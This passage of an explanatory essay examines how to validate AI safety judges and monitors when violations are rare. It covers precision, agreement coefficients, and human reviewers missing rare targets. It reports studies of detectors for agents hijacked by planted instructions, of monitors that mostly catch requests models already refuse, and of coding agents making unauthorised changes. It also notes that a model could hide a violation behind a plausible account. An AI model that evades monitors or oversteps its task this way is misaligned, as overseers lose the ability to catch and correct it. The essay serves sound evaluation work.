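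Precision does not carry over from such a sample. The second judge's flags would be correct about 99% of the time in the balanced sample but 8% of the time among the 100,000 outputs. In principle, a researcher can correct for this by measuring sensitivity and specificity in the balanced sample and recalculating precision at the real prevalence. But 50 safe outputs are far too few to estimate specificity accurately enough. If the judge raises no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. At 90% sensitivity and 0.1% prevalence, precision could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%.

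*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes (2026)* does a similar calculation for defences against impersonation. If 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence must cut its false alarm rate to 0.1% to keep about the same precision (47.4%). Since operators rarely know the base rate exactly, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

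Published evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents seldom do this. A hijacked agent is one that has obeyed instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an email it was reading. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share.

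Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors. One gave an attacked session a higher score than a normal one about 88% of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence. At the threshold they had fixed in training, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. The same error rates would give a precision of about 80% if half the sessions were attacks, and 0.4% if 0.1% were. They also varied the proportion of difficult harmless sessions while holding attacks at 2%, and this alone moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. The harmless sessions in a validation sample therefore have to resemble real traffic too.

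The choice of test set can change which judge looks best. *Baszta (2026)*, which describes a safety classifier for Polish text, cites earlier results on real user traffic in which the broad classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had a precision of 11.4% and the narrower Bielik Guard had 77.7%. One of the test sets used for *Baszta* is 43.7% harmful. Another is entirely harmful, so false alarms are impossible and flagging too freely does not lower a classifier's score. *Baszta* accepts both sets of results as correct for their own data and warns against applying a ranking from one to the other.

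The collected violations may also be easier to spot than those that occur in use. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses (2026)* compared seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless opening messages from a public archive of chatbot conversations. On one set of test requests, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model had refused than of those it had answered. When the monitors were set to flag only 0.1% of the harmless messages, two caught none of the answered requests. A researcher who fills a validation sample with requests that models refuse will therefore tend to overestimate how many dangerous requests a monitor catches when the model complies.

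The false-alarm rate didn't transfer well either. At the original setting, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from a second archive. For a judge with 90% sensitivity at 0.1% prevalence, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.6% would cut precision from 8.3% to 2.4%.

### When one miss costs more than a thousand false alarms

Agreement treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, since each is one disagreement. A team choosing a judge should care about the total cost:

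cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Among the 100,000 outputs, the silent judge misses all 100 violations, while the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity misses 10 and raises 999 false alarms. The second judge is better if a miss does more harm than about 11 false alarms. If a reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra violation caught takes less than an hour of work. Almost anyone would accept that to stop a reply with working instructions for a nerve agent, though perhaps not to find one flattering sentence. False alarms do more harm if the judge blocks replies automatically, because 999 people then lose a harmless answer.

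A precision of 8% can therefore be acceptable. The judge has narrowed 100,000 outputs to 1,089, and violations are about 83 times as common among those as in the full set. A person or a more expensive model can then review the 1,089.

When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a judge with much lower agreement can be much better. Suppose one miss is as bad as 5,000 false alarms. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity misses 10 of the 100 violations and raises 100 false alarms. It agrees with people 99.89% of the time, but its errors are as bad as 50,100 false alarms. Another judge misses only one violation but flags 5% of safe outputs, which adds 4,995 false alarms. It agrees with people only 95.0% of the time, but its errors are as bad as 9,995 false alarms, about a fifth of the first judge's total.

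Sensitivity is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on a rare kind of violation. If 99 of the 100 violations are insults and one is a recipe for a weapon, a judge that catches every insult and misses the recipe has a sensitivity of 99%. To measure how often the judge misses such recipes, the team needs many examples of them. If one output in 100,000 contains a recipe, the team would have to label about three million randomly sampled outputs to find 30.

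## Do kappa and other chance-corrected statistics solve the problem?

Cohen's kappa and similar coefficients correct for chance agreement, which can be high when violations are rare. A judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0, however often it agrees with people. But the coefficients define chance differently, so the same verdicts can score 0.15 on one and 0.99 on another.

### What counts as chance

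Four common coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ only in how they calculate chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected if both raters labeled outputs at random but kept flagging at their usual rates. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the standard flagged 50 and the judge flagged 45. At those rates, random raters would both flag an output 22.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.45) and both pass it 27.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.55), so chance agreement is 50%. Actual agreement was 85%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.85 − 0.50) by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − 0.50), which gives 0.70.

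Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement as how often two labels drawn from all raters' pooled labels would match. It can handle more than two raters and graded scales. With two raters, two possible labels and a large sample, it is almost identical to an older coefficient, Scott's pi. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the chance term for pi as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average of the two raters' flag rates.

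PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) sets chance agreement at one half, as if both raters tossed a coin, so it equals 2 × agreement − 1. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, lists several researchers who independently derived this formula and gave it other names.

Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, uses 2p(1 − p) as chance agreement. The idea is that raters guess only on difficult cases, and that if nearly all the labels are the same, few cases can have been difficult. This chance term is never more than one half.

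Youden's J is a different kind of statistic:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

It treats the human label as correct and has no separate term for chance. A judge that flags at random still scores 0, because it flags violations and safe outputs at the same rate.

None of these formulas counts how many agreements happened by chance. AgreeStat points out that chance agreement is "loosely defined", and that Cohen's formula gives a probability of agreement only if the two raters' labels are independent, which is hardly the case when a judge and a reviewer have read the same reply.

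### The prevalence paradox

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described how two raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa when one label is much more common than the other. The table below shows the effect for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, assuming the human labels are correct.

| Prevalence | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
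| 50% | 94.5% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Krippendorff's alpha is within 0.01 of kappa in every row. At 0.1% prevalence, two random raters with these flag rates would agree 98.8% of the time, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the judge's false alarms remove most of that margin.

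People often treat the 0.15 as a defect of kappa, but it does reflect something real. When violations are rare, kappa is almost equal to the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × violations caught ÷ (all flags + all violations)

At 0.1% prevalence, F1 is also 0.15 because about 92% of the judge's flags are false alarms, which matters to a team that has to act on each flag.

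Kappa is a much poorer guide to missed violations. Suppose another judge catches 30% of violations and flags one safe output in 10,000. At 0.1% prevalence, its kappa is 0.43, nearly three times the first judge's, even though it misses 70% of violations and the first judge misses 10%.

The customary names for ranges of kappa don't help either. A kappa of 0.89 counts as "almost perfect" and 0.15 as "slight", but the table shows both values for a judge whose error rates never change. Landis and Koch, who proposed the names, acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

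### A gap of 40 points

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend reporting kappa or alpha as the main figure for any judge. They tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people choose between two chatbot answers or call a tie, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement.

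Chance agreement for three labels is lowest, at one third, when raters use all three equally often, and it approaches 1 as one label takes over. Kappa therefore tends to be higher when labels are balanced, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes. Norman and colleagues argue the opposite. They explain the gap by saying that people use MT-Bench's three labels about equally often and that this balance raises chance agreement. With chance agreement at one third, the figure they use, agreement of 80% to 85% would give a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78, but they report about 0.48.

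The more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The raw agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 with chance at one third corresponds to 65% agreement. We would see this if people called about 23% of the comparisons ties and the judges matched almost none of those but 85% of the rest.

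The other two benchmarks fit this explanation. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is one half, so agreement should exceed kappa by the rate of disagreement.

| Benchmark | Average disagreement | Average gap between agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (which answer is objectively correct) | 20.9% | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench (which answer people preferred) | 8.8% | 10.2 points |
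| MT-Bench (ties left out of agreement) | 17.0% | 38.6 points |

The gap is large only on MT-Bench. It is small on RewardBench mainly because the judges make fewer errors there. RewardBench's labels are balanced because Norman and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, although they describe the labels as imbalanced.

Their case for reporting more than raw agreement doesn't depend on the 40 points. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, so a good kappa on one set of outputs is little evidence of how a judge will do on another. They also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each judge repeated its own verdicts. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench even though swapping the order of the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts, because alpha counts repeating the same bias as consistency.

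### Repairs that reward silence

PABAK and AC1 change little as violations become rarer, which many researchers regard as their main advantage. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa and AC1 against prevalence for raters with fixed sensitivity and specificity, and also finds AC1 more robust because it stays consistent with observed agreement.

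For a safety judge, staying in line with observed agreement is the problem. Here are three judges at 1% prevalence:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | J | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Flags 1% of outputs at random | 98.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 98.9% | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.978 | 0.989 |

The judge that never flags anything gets the highest PABAK and the highest AC1. Even the random one gets an AC1 of 0.98.

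For PABAK this follows from the formula, since 2 × agreement − 1 always ranks judges in the same order as agreement. It is less obvious for AC1, which sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p). That is how often two raters would disagree if both flagged at random at rate p. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, identify this as the basic difference between the coefficients and warn against applying the usual labels for kappa values to AC1. As flags become rarer, chance agreement approaches 1 for kappa and 0 for AC1, so AC1 subtracts almost nothing.

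Gwet's reasoning about difficult cases may suit two experienced doctors who both recognise a rare disease, but not a judge whose ability to recognise violations is being tested. A judge that never flags anything produces very lopsided labels, and under AC1 such labels count as a sign that the cases were easy.

Real data can look like this. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a pair of clinicians whose diagnoses of dependent personality disorder had a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. We would get those values if one clinician had diagnosed the disorder in one patient in ten and the other had diagnosed it in nobody. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar constructed case, in which all the raters' agreements are on the same label. Kappa is negative in that case, and AC1 is close to raw agreement.

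Researchers who validate judges also use these repairs. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two people compare pairs of answers. They reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because kappa falls sharply when labels are skewed. On one set of 100 pairs, the two people agreed 96% of the time, PABAK was 0.92 and AC1 was 0.958. But both judged the plainer answer better in only one pair, and they disagreed on four. Kappa would be about 0.3. Zhao and colleagues intended these pairs to be borderline and don't use them as their main evidence, so the high figures do little harm there. For a safety judge, the same pattern could mean that two raters rarely flag the same violation.

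### Youden's J and a choice between two judges

J does distinguish the silent judge from the good one, and it doesn't change with prevalence. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper mainly from Meta, that researchers should use J to choose judges. For reporting, they prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

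The paper's safety example compares two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 are violations. Judge A misses 20 violations and judge B misses 36. The table adds a judge that never flags anything, along with kappa, PABAK and AC1 values calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 83) | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
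| Agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

Of these statistics, only J ranks A first. Kappa rules out the silent judge but still ranks B above A, so a team that selects by kappa would miss 16 more violations and get 64 fewer false alarms. When the violations are severe, that is almost certainly a worse result.

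Collot and colleagues have a more general argument for J, based on how researchers use judges to compare models. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge will report a rate of

measured rate = false-alarm rate + J × x

The false-alarm rate adds the same amount to every model's measured rate, so it cancels when we subtract one model's measured rate from another's. The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by J. A judge with a J of 0.61 shrinks every difference to 61% of its true size.

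Suppose one model breaks the rule in 2% of its outputs and another in 5%. Judge A would flag about 15.7% of the first model's outputs and 17.6% of the second's, while judge B would flag about 8.5% and 10.0%. Both judges badly overstate how often either model breaks the rule, but A preserves more of the true 3-point gap, about 1.8 points compared with 1.5 for B.

Collot and colleagues recommend using the judge with the higher J to compare models, inferring that its comparison will be more reliable. That doesn't always follow, because a judge with a higher J can also raise more false alarms, which add noise, as A does here. For the gap in this example to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 3,300 outputs from each model with A, but only about 3,100 with B. A gives the clearer comparison only when the models' violation rates are above roughly 7%.

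They also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of comparisons, against 67.5% for agreement and 61.7% for F1. However, they drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random from 0 to 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and they drew violation rates from 1% to 50%. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how to choose between two competent judges when one output in a thousand is a violation.

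### What J leaves out

J gives equal weight to the two error rates, so when violations are rare, a single miss counts more than a single false alarm. In the sample of 1,000, catching one more violation raises J by 1/83 and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/917, so a miss counts as much as 11 false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, it would count as much as 999. This weight should depend on how much harm a miss does, but in J it depends on how rare violations are.

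J also doesn't measure precision. In another example in the same paper, one judge has 25% sensitivity and 97.5% specificity, and a stricter judge has 20% sensitivity and no false alarms. The first judge has the higher J, 0.225 compared with 0.20. But if these rates held at 0.1% prevalence, only 1% of the first judge's flags would be correct, compared with all of the stricter judge's. Few teams would choose the first judge as a monitor. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise also checking the separate error rates.

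Errors in the reviewers' labels can also distort J. Collot and colleagues dismiss kappa partly because correcting for chance is irrelevant "when the ground truth is known", but in a safety validation it usually isn't known. Suppose 10,000 outputs include 100 violations, and reviewers flag all 100 but wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 safe outputs. A judge that makes no mistakes would match only 100 of their 199 flags. Its measured sensitivity would be about 50% and its J about 0.50, even though the reviewers were right about 99% of the outputs.

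The shrinking argument holds only if the judge has the same error rates on every model it compares. If the judge is more lenient toward outputs from its own model family, as some studies have found, the false alarms and misses no longer cancel, and J can't correct for the difference.

### When kappa is close to zero

The coding-agent benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, by Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), shows how hard it can be to interpret a low kappa. It tests whether agents overstep their task, for example by changing files or installing software that nobody asked for. Three people labelled 200 runs, and Do and colleagues compared the majority label for each run with the verdicts of three judges.

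The chosen judge, Gemini-3-Flash, agreed with people 96.5% of the time on whether an agent had read the right files, with a kappa of 0.85. It also agreed with them 92.5% of the time on unauthorised changes to the computing environment and 93.5% of the time on wasteful use of resources, but with kappas of only −0.01 and −0.02, respectively.

Do and colleagues attribute the low values largely to the prevalence paradox. People rarely found these two violations, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero. They also note that most disagreements involved very long logs, where a judge may lose track of what the agent has done.

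With so few violations and so much agreement, kappa can be negative only if the judge and the human raters never flagged the same run. The paradox can make a competent judge's kappa small, as in the earlier table, but it doesn't explain a negative one, because a judge that catches most violations and seldom raises false alarms still has a positive kappa.

The published figures even allow us to work out the counts, provided that agreement and kappa both refer to the majority labels on the same 200 runs. Only one set of whole numbers fits all three judges. People flagged one run for changes to the environment, and none of the judges flagged that run. Gemini-3-Flash flagged 14 others. People flagged three runs for wasting resources, with these results:

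| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Runs the judge flagged | Of the three that people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 105 | 2 |

The three kappas are almost identical, but the judges behave very differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged more than half of all runs, including two of the three it was supposed to catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged one run, which was not among those three.

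Three violations are too few to show that Gemini-3-Flash is a bad judge. A judge that catches 63% of such violations would still miss all three about 5% of the time. Do and colleagues are therefore right that these kappas are weak evidence against their judge, but neither the kappas nor the 93.5% agreement is evidence that it works.

The judge's flags are a more immediate concern because the benchmark's results depend on them. The benchmark reports that one agent made unauthorised changes to its environment in 53% of runs on one type of task. In the validation, people confirmed none of the 14 runs that Gemini-3-Flash had flagged for such changes. Differences in the instructions may explain some of this disagreement. Annotators were told to count a change only if it was unnecessary or unauthorised and to leave out most ordinary file edits, while the judge's prompt had no such exclusion.

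A similar pattern can arise when violations are the common label. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three judges to confirm that attacks had made a weak model fail, and they voted "fail" 90% to 97% of the time. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, but kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11. The percentages fit 30 outputs, rather than the 45 the paper gives, and imply that no two judges passed the same output. Khandelwal recommends treating a kappa near zero as a sign of skewed labels rather than as proof that the judges are unrelated. That is reasonable, but these results don't show that the judges can agree on a pass.

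In both studies, the counts for the rare label are more informative than any coefficient. From "the judge caught none of three," a reader can see that the result is bad and that it rests on very little data. Even that count is accurate only if the human labels are correct, and the people who read the coding agents' long logs may also have missed violations.

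## How well do human reviewers find rare violations?

Human reviewers make mistakes, although the last two sections mostly treated their labels as correct. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from people searching pictures rather than reading text.

### Guns in luggage and cancers in mammograms

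In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images, somewhat like the ones airport screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, report these figures and found much the same effect. Ten of their participants looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one and 31% when only 2% did. They hardly ever raised a false alarm, so they still judged 99.3% of the images correctly when tools were rare.

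Wolfe describes two later experiments in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. In the first, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage, where 20 threats could be spread across 40 bags or 1,000, for example. People missed about 20% of the threats when they were common and about 40% when they were rare. Searching 1,000 bags is also more tedious than searching 40, so boredom may explain some of the difference.

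The second experiment tested professionals at their own work. Wolfe's team slipped 100 mammography cases, 50 of them with cancer, into a Boston hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. A group of radiologists also read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the single session and 30% in the normal workload.

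Violations can be much rarer than 1%, as were some of the targets in Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which covers millions of searches by game players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may simply have been harder to see.

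These results suggest that a team will have trouble measuring a judge's misses on random live traffic, because human reviewers will miss some violations too. In the earlier example of 30,000 random outputs with about 30 violations, reviewers who miss 30% of them, as the radiologists did in the clinic, will find about 21 and label the other nine or so safe. Violations are more common in a balanced validation sample, which makes them easier to find, so reviewers' labels there may be more accurate than their labels in real monitoring.

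### Why rare targets get missed

The usual explanation is that rarity changes both how much evidence people need before they say yes and how long they search before they give up and say no.

To calculate the effect of the first threshold, suppose a reviewer mentally scores each output by how suspicious it seems. Scores for safe outputs average 0 and scores for violations average 2, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer flags anything that scores above a chosen level.

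| Level at which the reviewer flags | Violations missed | Safe outputs flagged | Correct labels at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.8 | 42.1% | 3.6% | 96.0% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling violations from safe outputs in both rows. Raising the threshold makes the labels more accurate overall but more than doubles the miss rate. A team that pays or ranks reviewers by their accuracy therefore encourages them to miss violations.

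In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large), but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed (0.13, which is compatible with no change). The first figure is probably an overestimate, because effects were larger in smaller studies, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

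Eye-tracking evidence supports the second threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

Fleck and Mitroff found that many of the misses were slips by people who had seen the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. They let another ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. This group missed 27% of the rare tools before corrections and 10% after, the same miss rate as at 10% prevalence. They concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates, and they doubted that such slips matter much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. The mammography experiment suggests that rarity matters in radiology anyway, presumably for other reasons. A reviewer who reads a transcript for several minutes is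 closer to the radiologist than to someone pressing a key every three seconds.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

Teams often deal with human error by asking several people and taking the majority label. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps when targets are rare. Its first study reanalysed two experiments in which students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. Three specialists in blood disease had supplied the correct answers.

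In one experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous. In the other, 57 students saw either mostly blocks with 10% cancerous cells or mostly blocks with 90%, plus some balanced blocks. The researchers told the students the proportion before each block and gave no feedback during the main task. As cancerous cells became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell.

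At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues then drew seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority, repeating this 100 times. In most conditions the majority made fewer errors than an individual, but at 10% prevalence it missed slightly more cancerous cells, and its miss rate rose as the number of votes increased from one to three, five and seven.

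A simple formula shows why. Suppose each person recognises a cancerous cell with probability *p*, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three recognise it or exactly two do:

probability that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Voting helps if *p* is 0.7, because the majority is then right 78.4% of the time. But *p* is 0.489 for the average student here, so the majority is right only 48.4% of the time, or about 47.6% with seven voters. Voting favors the more likely answer, so it lowers accuracy when *p* is below 0.5.

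The formula is a simplification, since some cells are easier to recognise than others and people tend to get the same ones wrong. But it shows that a label from seven people isn't necessarily better than a label from one. Reporting a majority label doesn't show that the majority usually recognises a violation.

### Changing the feedback and correcting the crowd

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on those. The other two thirds needed labels, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, and whether users gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

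When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the others. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the images to label were the same. They had apparently learned from the feedback how often to call a cell cancerous.

Probability ratings helped once the researchers combined nine people's answers. A crowd that gave yes-or-no answers after unbalanced feedback missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and averaging probabilities cut that rate considerably. Someone who thinks a cell is 45% likely to be cancerous has to answer "no" in a yes-or-no task, but averaging probabilities preserves the information that they were unsure.

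The third remedy was recalibration, which uses the images with known answers to correct the probabilities people gave. The correction was

ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + β

where *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one. The value of β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a rating of 35% becomes 59%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

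Recalibrating each person separately raised individual misses to about 60% in the group with unbalanced feedback, perhaps because each person had rated too few images with known answers to give a stable correction. Averaging nine of these ratings still left misses at around 55%. The averages separated cancerous cells from the others quite well, but the 50% cutoff was too high. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average rating between 29% and 43% were cancerous. When the researchers recalibrated the averages as well, most such images rose above 50%, and misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

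This is encouraging, but the correction needs images whose true labels are known, and a safety team may have few or no such examples of severe violations. The experiment also went no lower than 20% prevalence, which is 200 times the 0.1% used in the earlier calculations.

### Does the effect carry over to text?

All of these experiments use visual tasks. A reviewer can spot a knife in an X-ray by glancing at the right place, but finding a violation in a chatbot's reply can require reading, background knowledge and interpreting the rule. Epping and colleagues warn that the effect may be stronger or weaker in content moderation.

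Email security is a closer comparison because an email attack is mostly text and is designed to look ordinary, as a harmful reply may be. In one simulation, participants each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. But that rate meant only three attacks per person, and recognising a scam is a different task from applying a written safety rule.

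Feedback could even reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories, without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. When they got feedback, they narrowed it instead. People who label AI outputs usually get no feedback on each item, so they may start flagging borderline replies as clear violations become scarce. The human labels would then contain more false alarms, and a judge that correctly passed those replies would appear to have missed violations.

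It is hard to predict which way a particular team of reviewers will drift. Caruso and colleagues think feedback works mainly by teaching people how rare the target is. That fits Epping's first study, in which students knew the proportions but got no feedback during the main task, and missed half the rare cells. Reviewers told that only one output in a thousand breaks the rule may therefore behave more like baggage screeners than like people sorting items who don't know the proportions.

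### Long logs and reasonable-looking answers

Reviewers of AI agents often have to check a long record of actions instead of a short reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Researchers know little about how well human evaluation works in these systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that experiments on human oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real use are only beginning.

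In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made a visible check fail, or had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem or misread evidence that did.

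In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts from people's own work. One person admitted to reading little of an agent's work unless something seemed broken. But a safety violation may not make anything seem broken. For example, an agent may use a password without permission and still finish its task perfectly.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent several jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. The employees and the agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. A participant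 believed this, but the cart contained only two of them.

The errors in these tasks weren't rare, so the prevalence effect can't be the main explanation. Participants found the logs long, repetitive and hard to return to. With summaries, the problem was that people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Of the three designs tested in the second study, people found errors least often with the flowchart, which emphasised the process most.

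For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old display that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed. The rise in misplaced confidence is still worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

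The agent in these studies wasn't trying to deceive reviewers, but its plausible accounts of its work still led them to approve wrong answers. A model trying to hide a violation could write a more persuasive account.

Reviewers can also miss violations because they don't know what to look for, and more time doesn't help much with that. Programmers can run the code they are checking, but a reviewer who reads instructions for making a toxin can't try them out, and without training in chemistry has to rely on how the text looks. Such a reviewer may flag a frightening recipe that would never work and pass a dull purification protocol that supplies the one step an attacker was missing.

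### Do experts with more time do better?

Safety teams could use trained specialists and give them time and context, and there is some evidence that this helps. Medical Xpress (2013) reported an experiment in which students and professional airport screeners searched displays for target shapes. The students were 82% accurate and took 3.86 seconds per display. Two groups of screeners were 87% and 88% accurate and took more than six seconds. Because the screeners were both trained and slower, the comparison doesn't show how much training and time each contributed.

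Rarity still seems to affect experts. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifted their thresholds. The Boston radiologists had years of training and were assessing real patients, but they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic. Training can make people better at recognising a target without stopping them from demanding more evidence when targets are rare.

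Extra time alone has also done little to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the search, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was interrupting the main search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) likewise describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn.

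Experts are most clearly needed where the limit is knowledge, since a layperson can't recognise a working synthesis however common such violations are.

### Two clinicians, two verdicts on the judge

Even specialists may not agree on the standard. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and recorded how four models replied. A reply counted as good if it noticed that something was missing, asked about it or expressed suitable uncertainty, and as unsafe if it gave a confident answer anyway.

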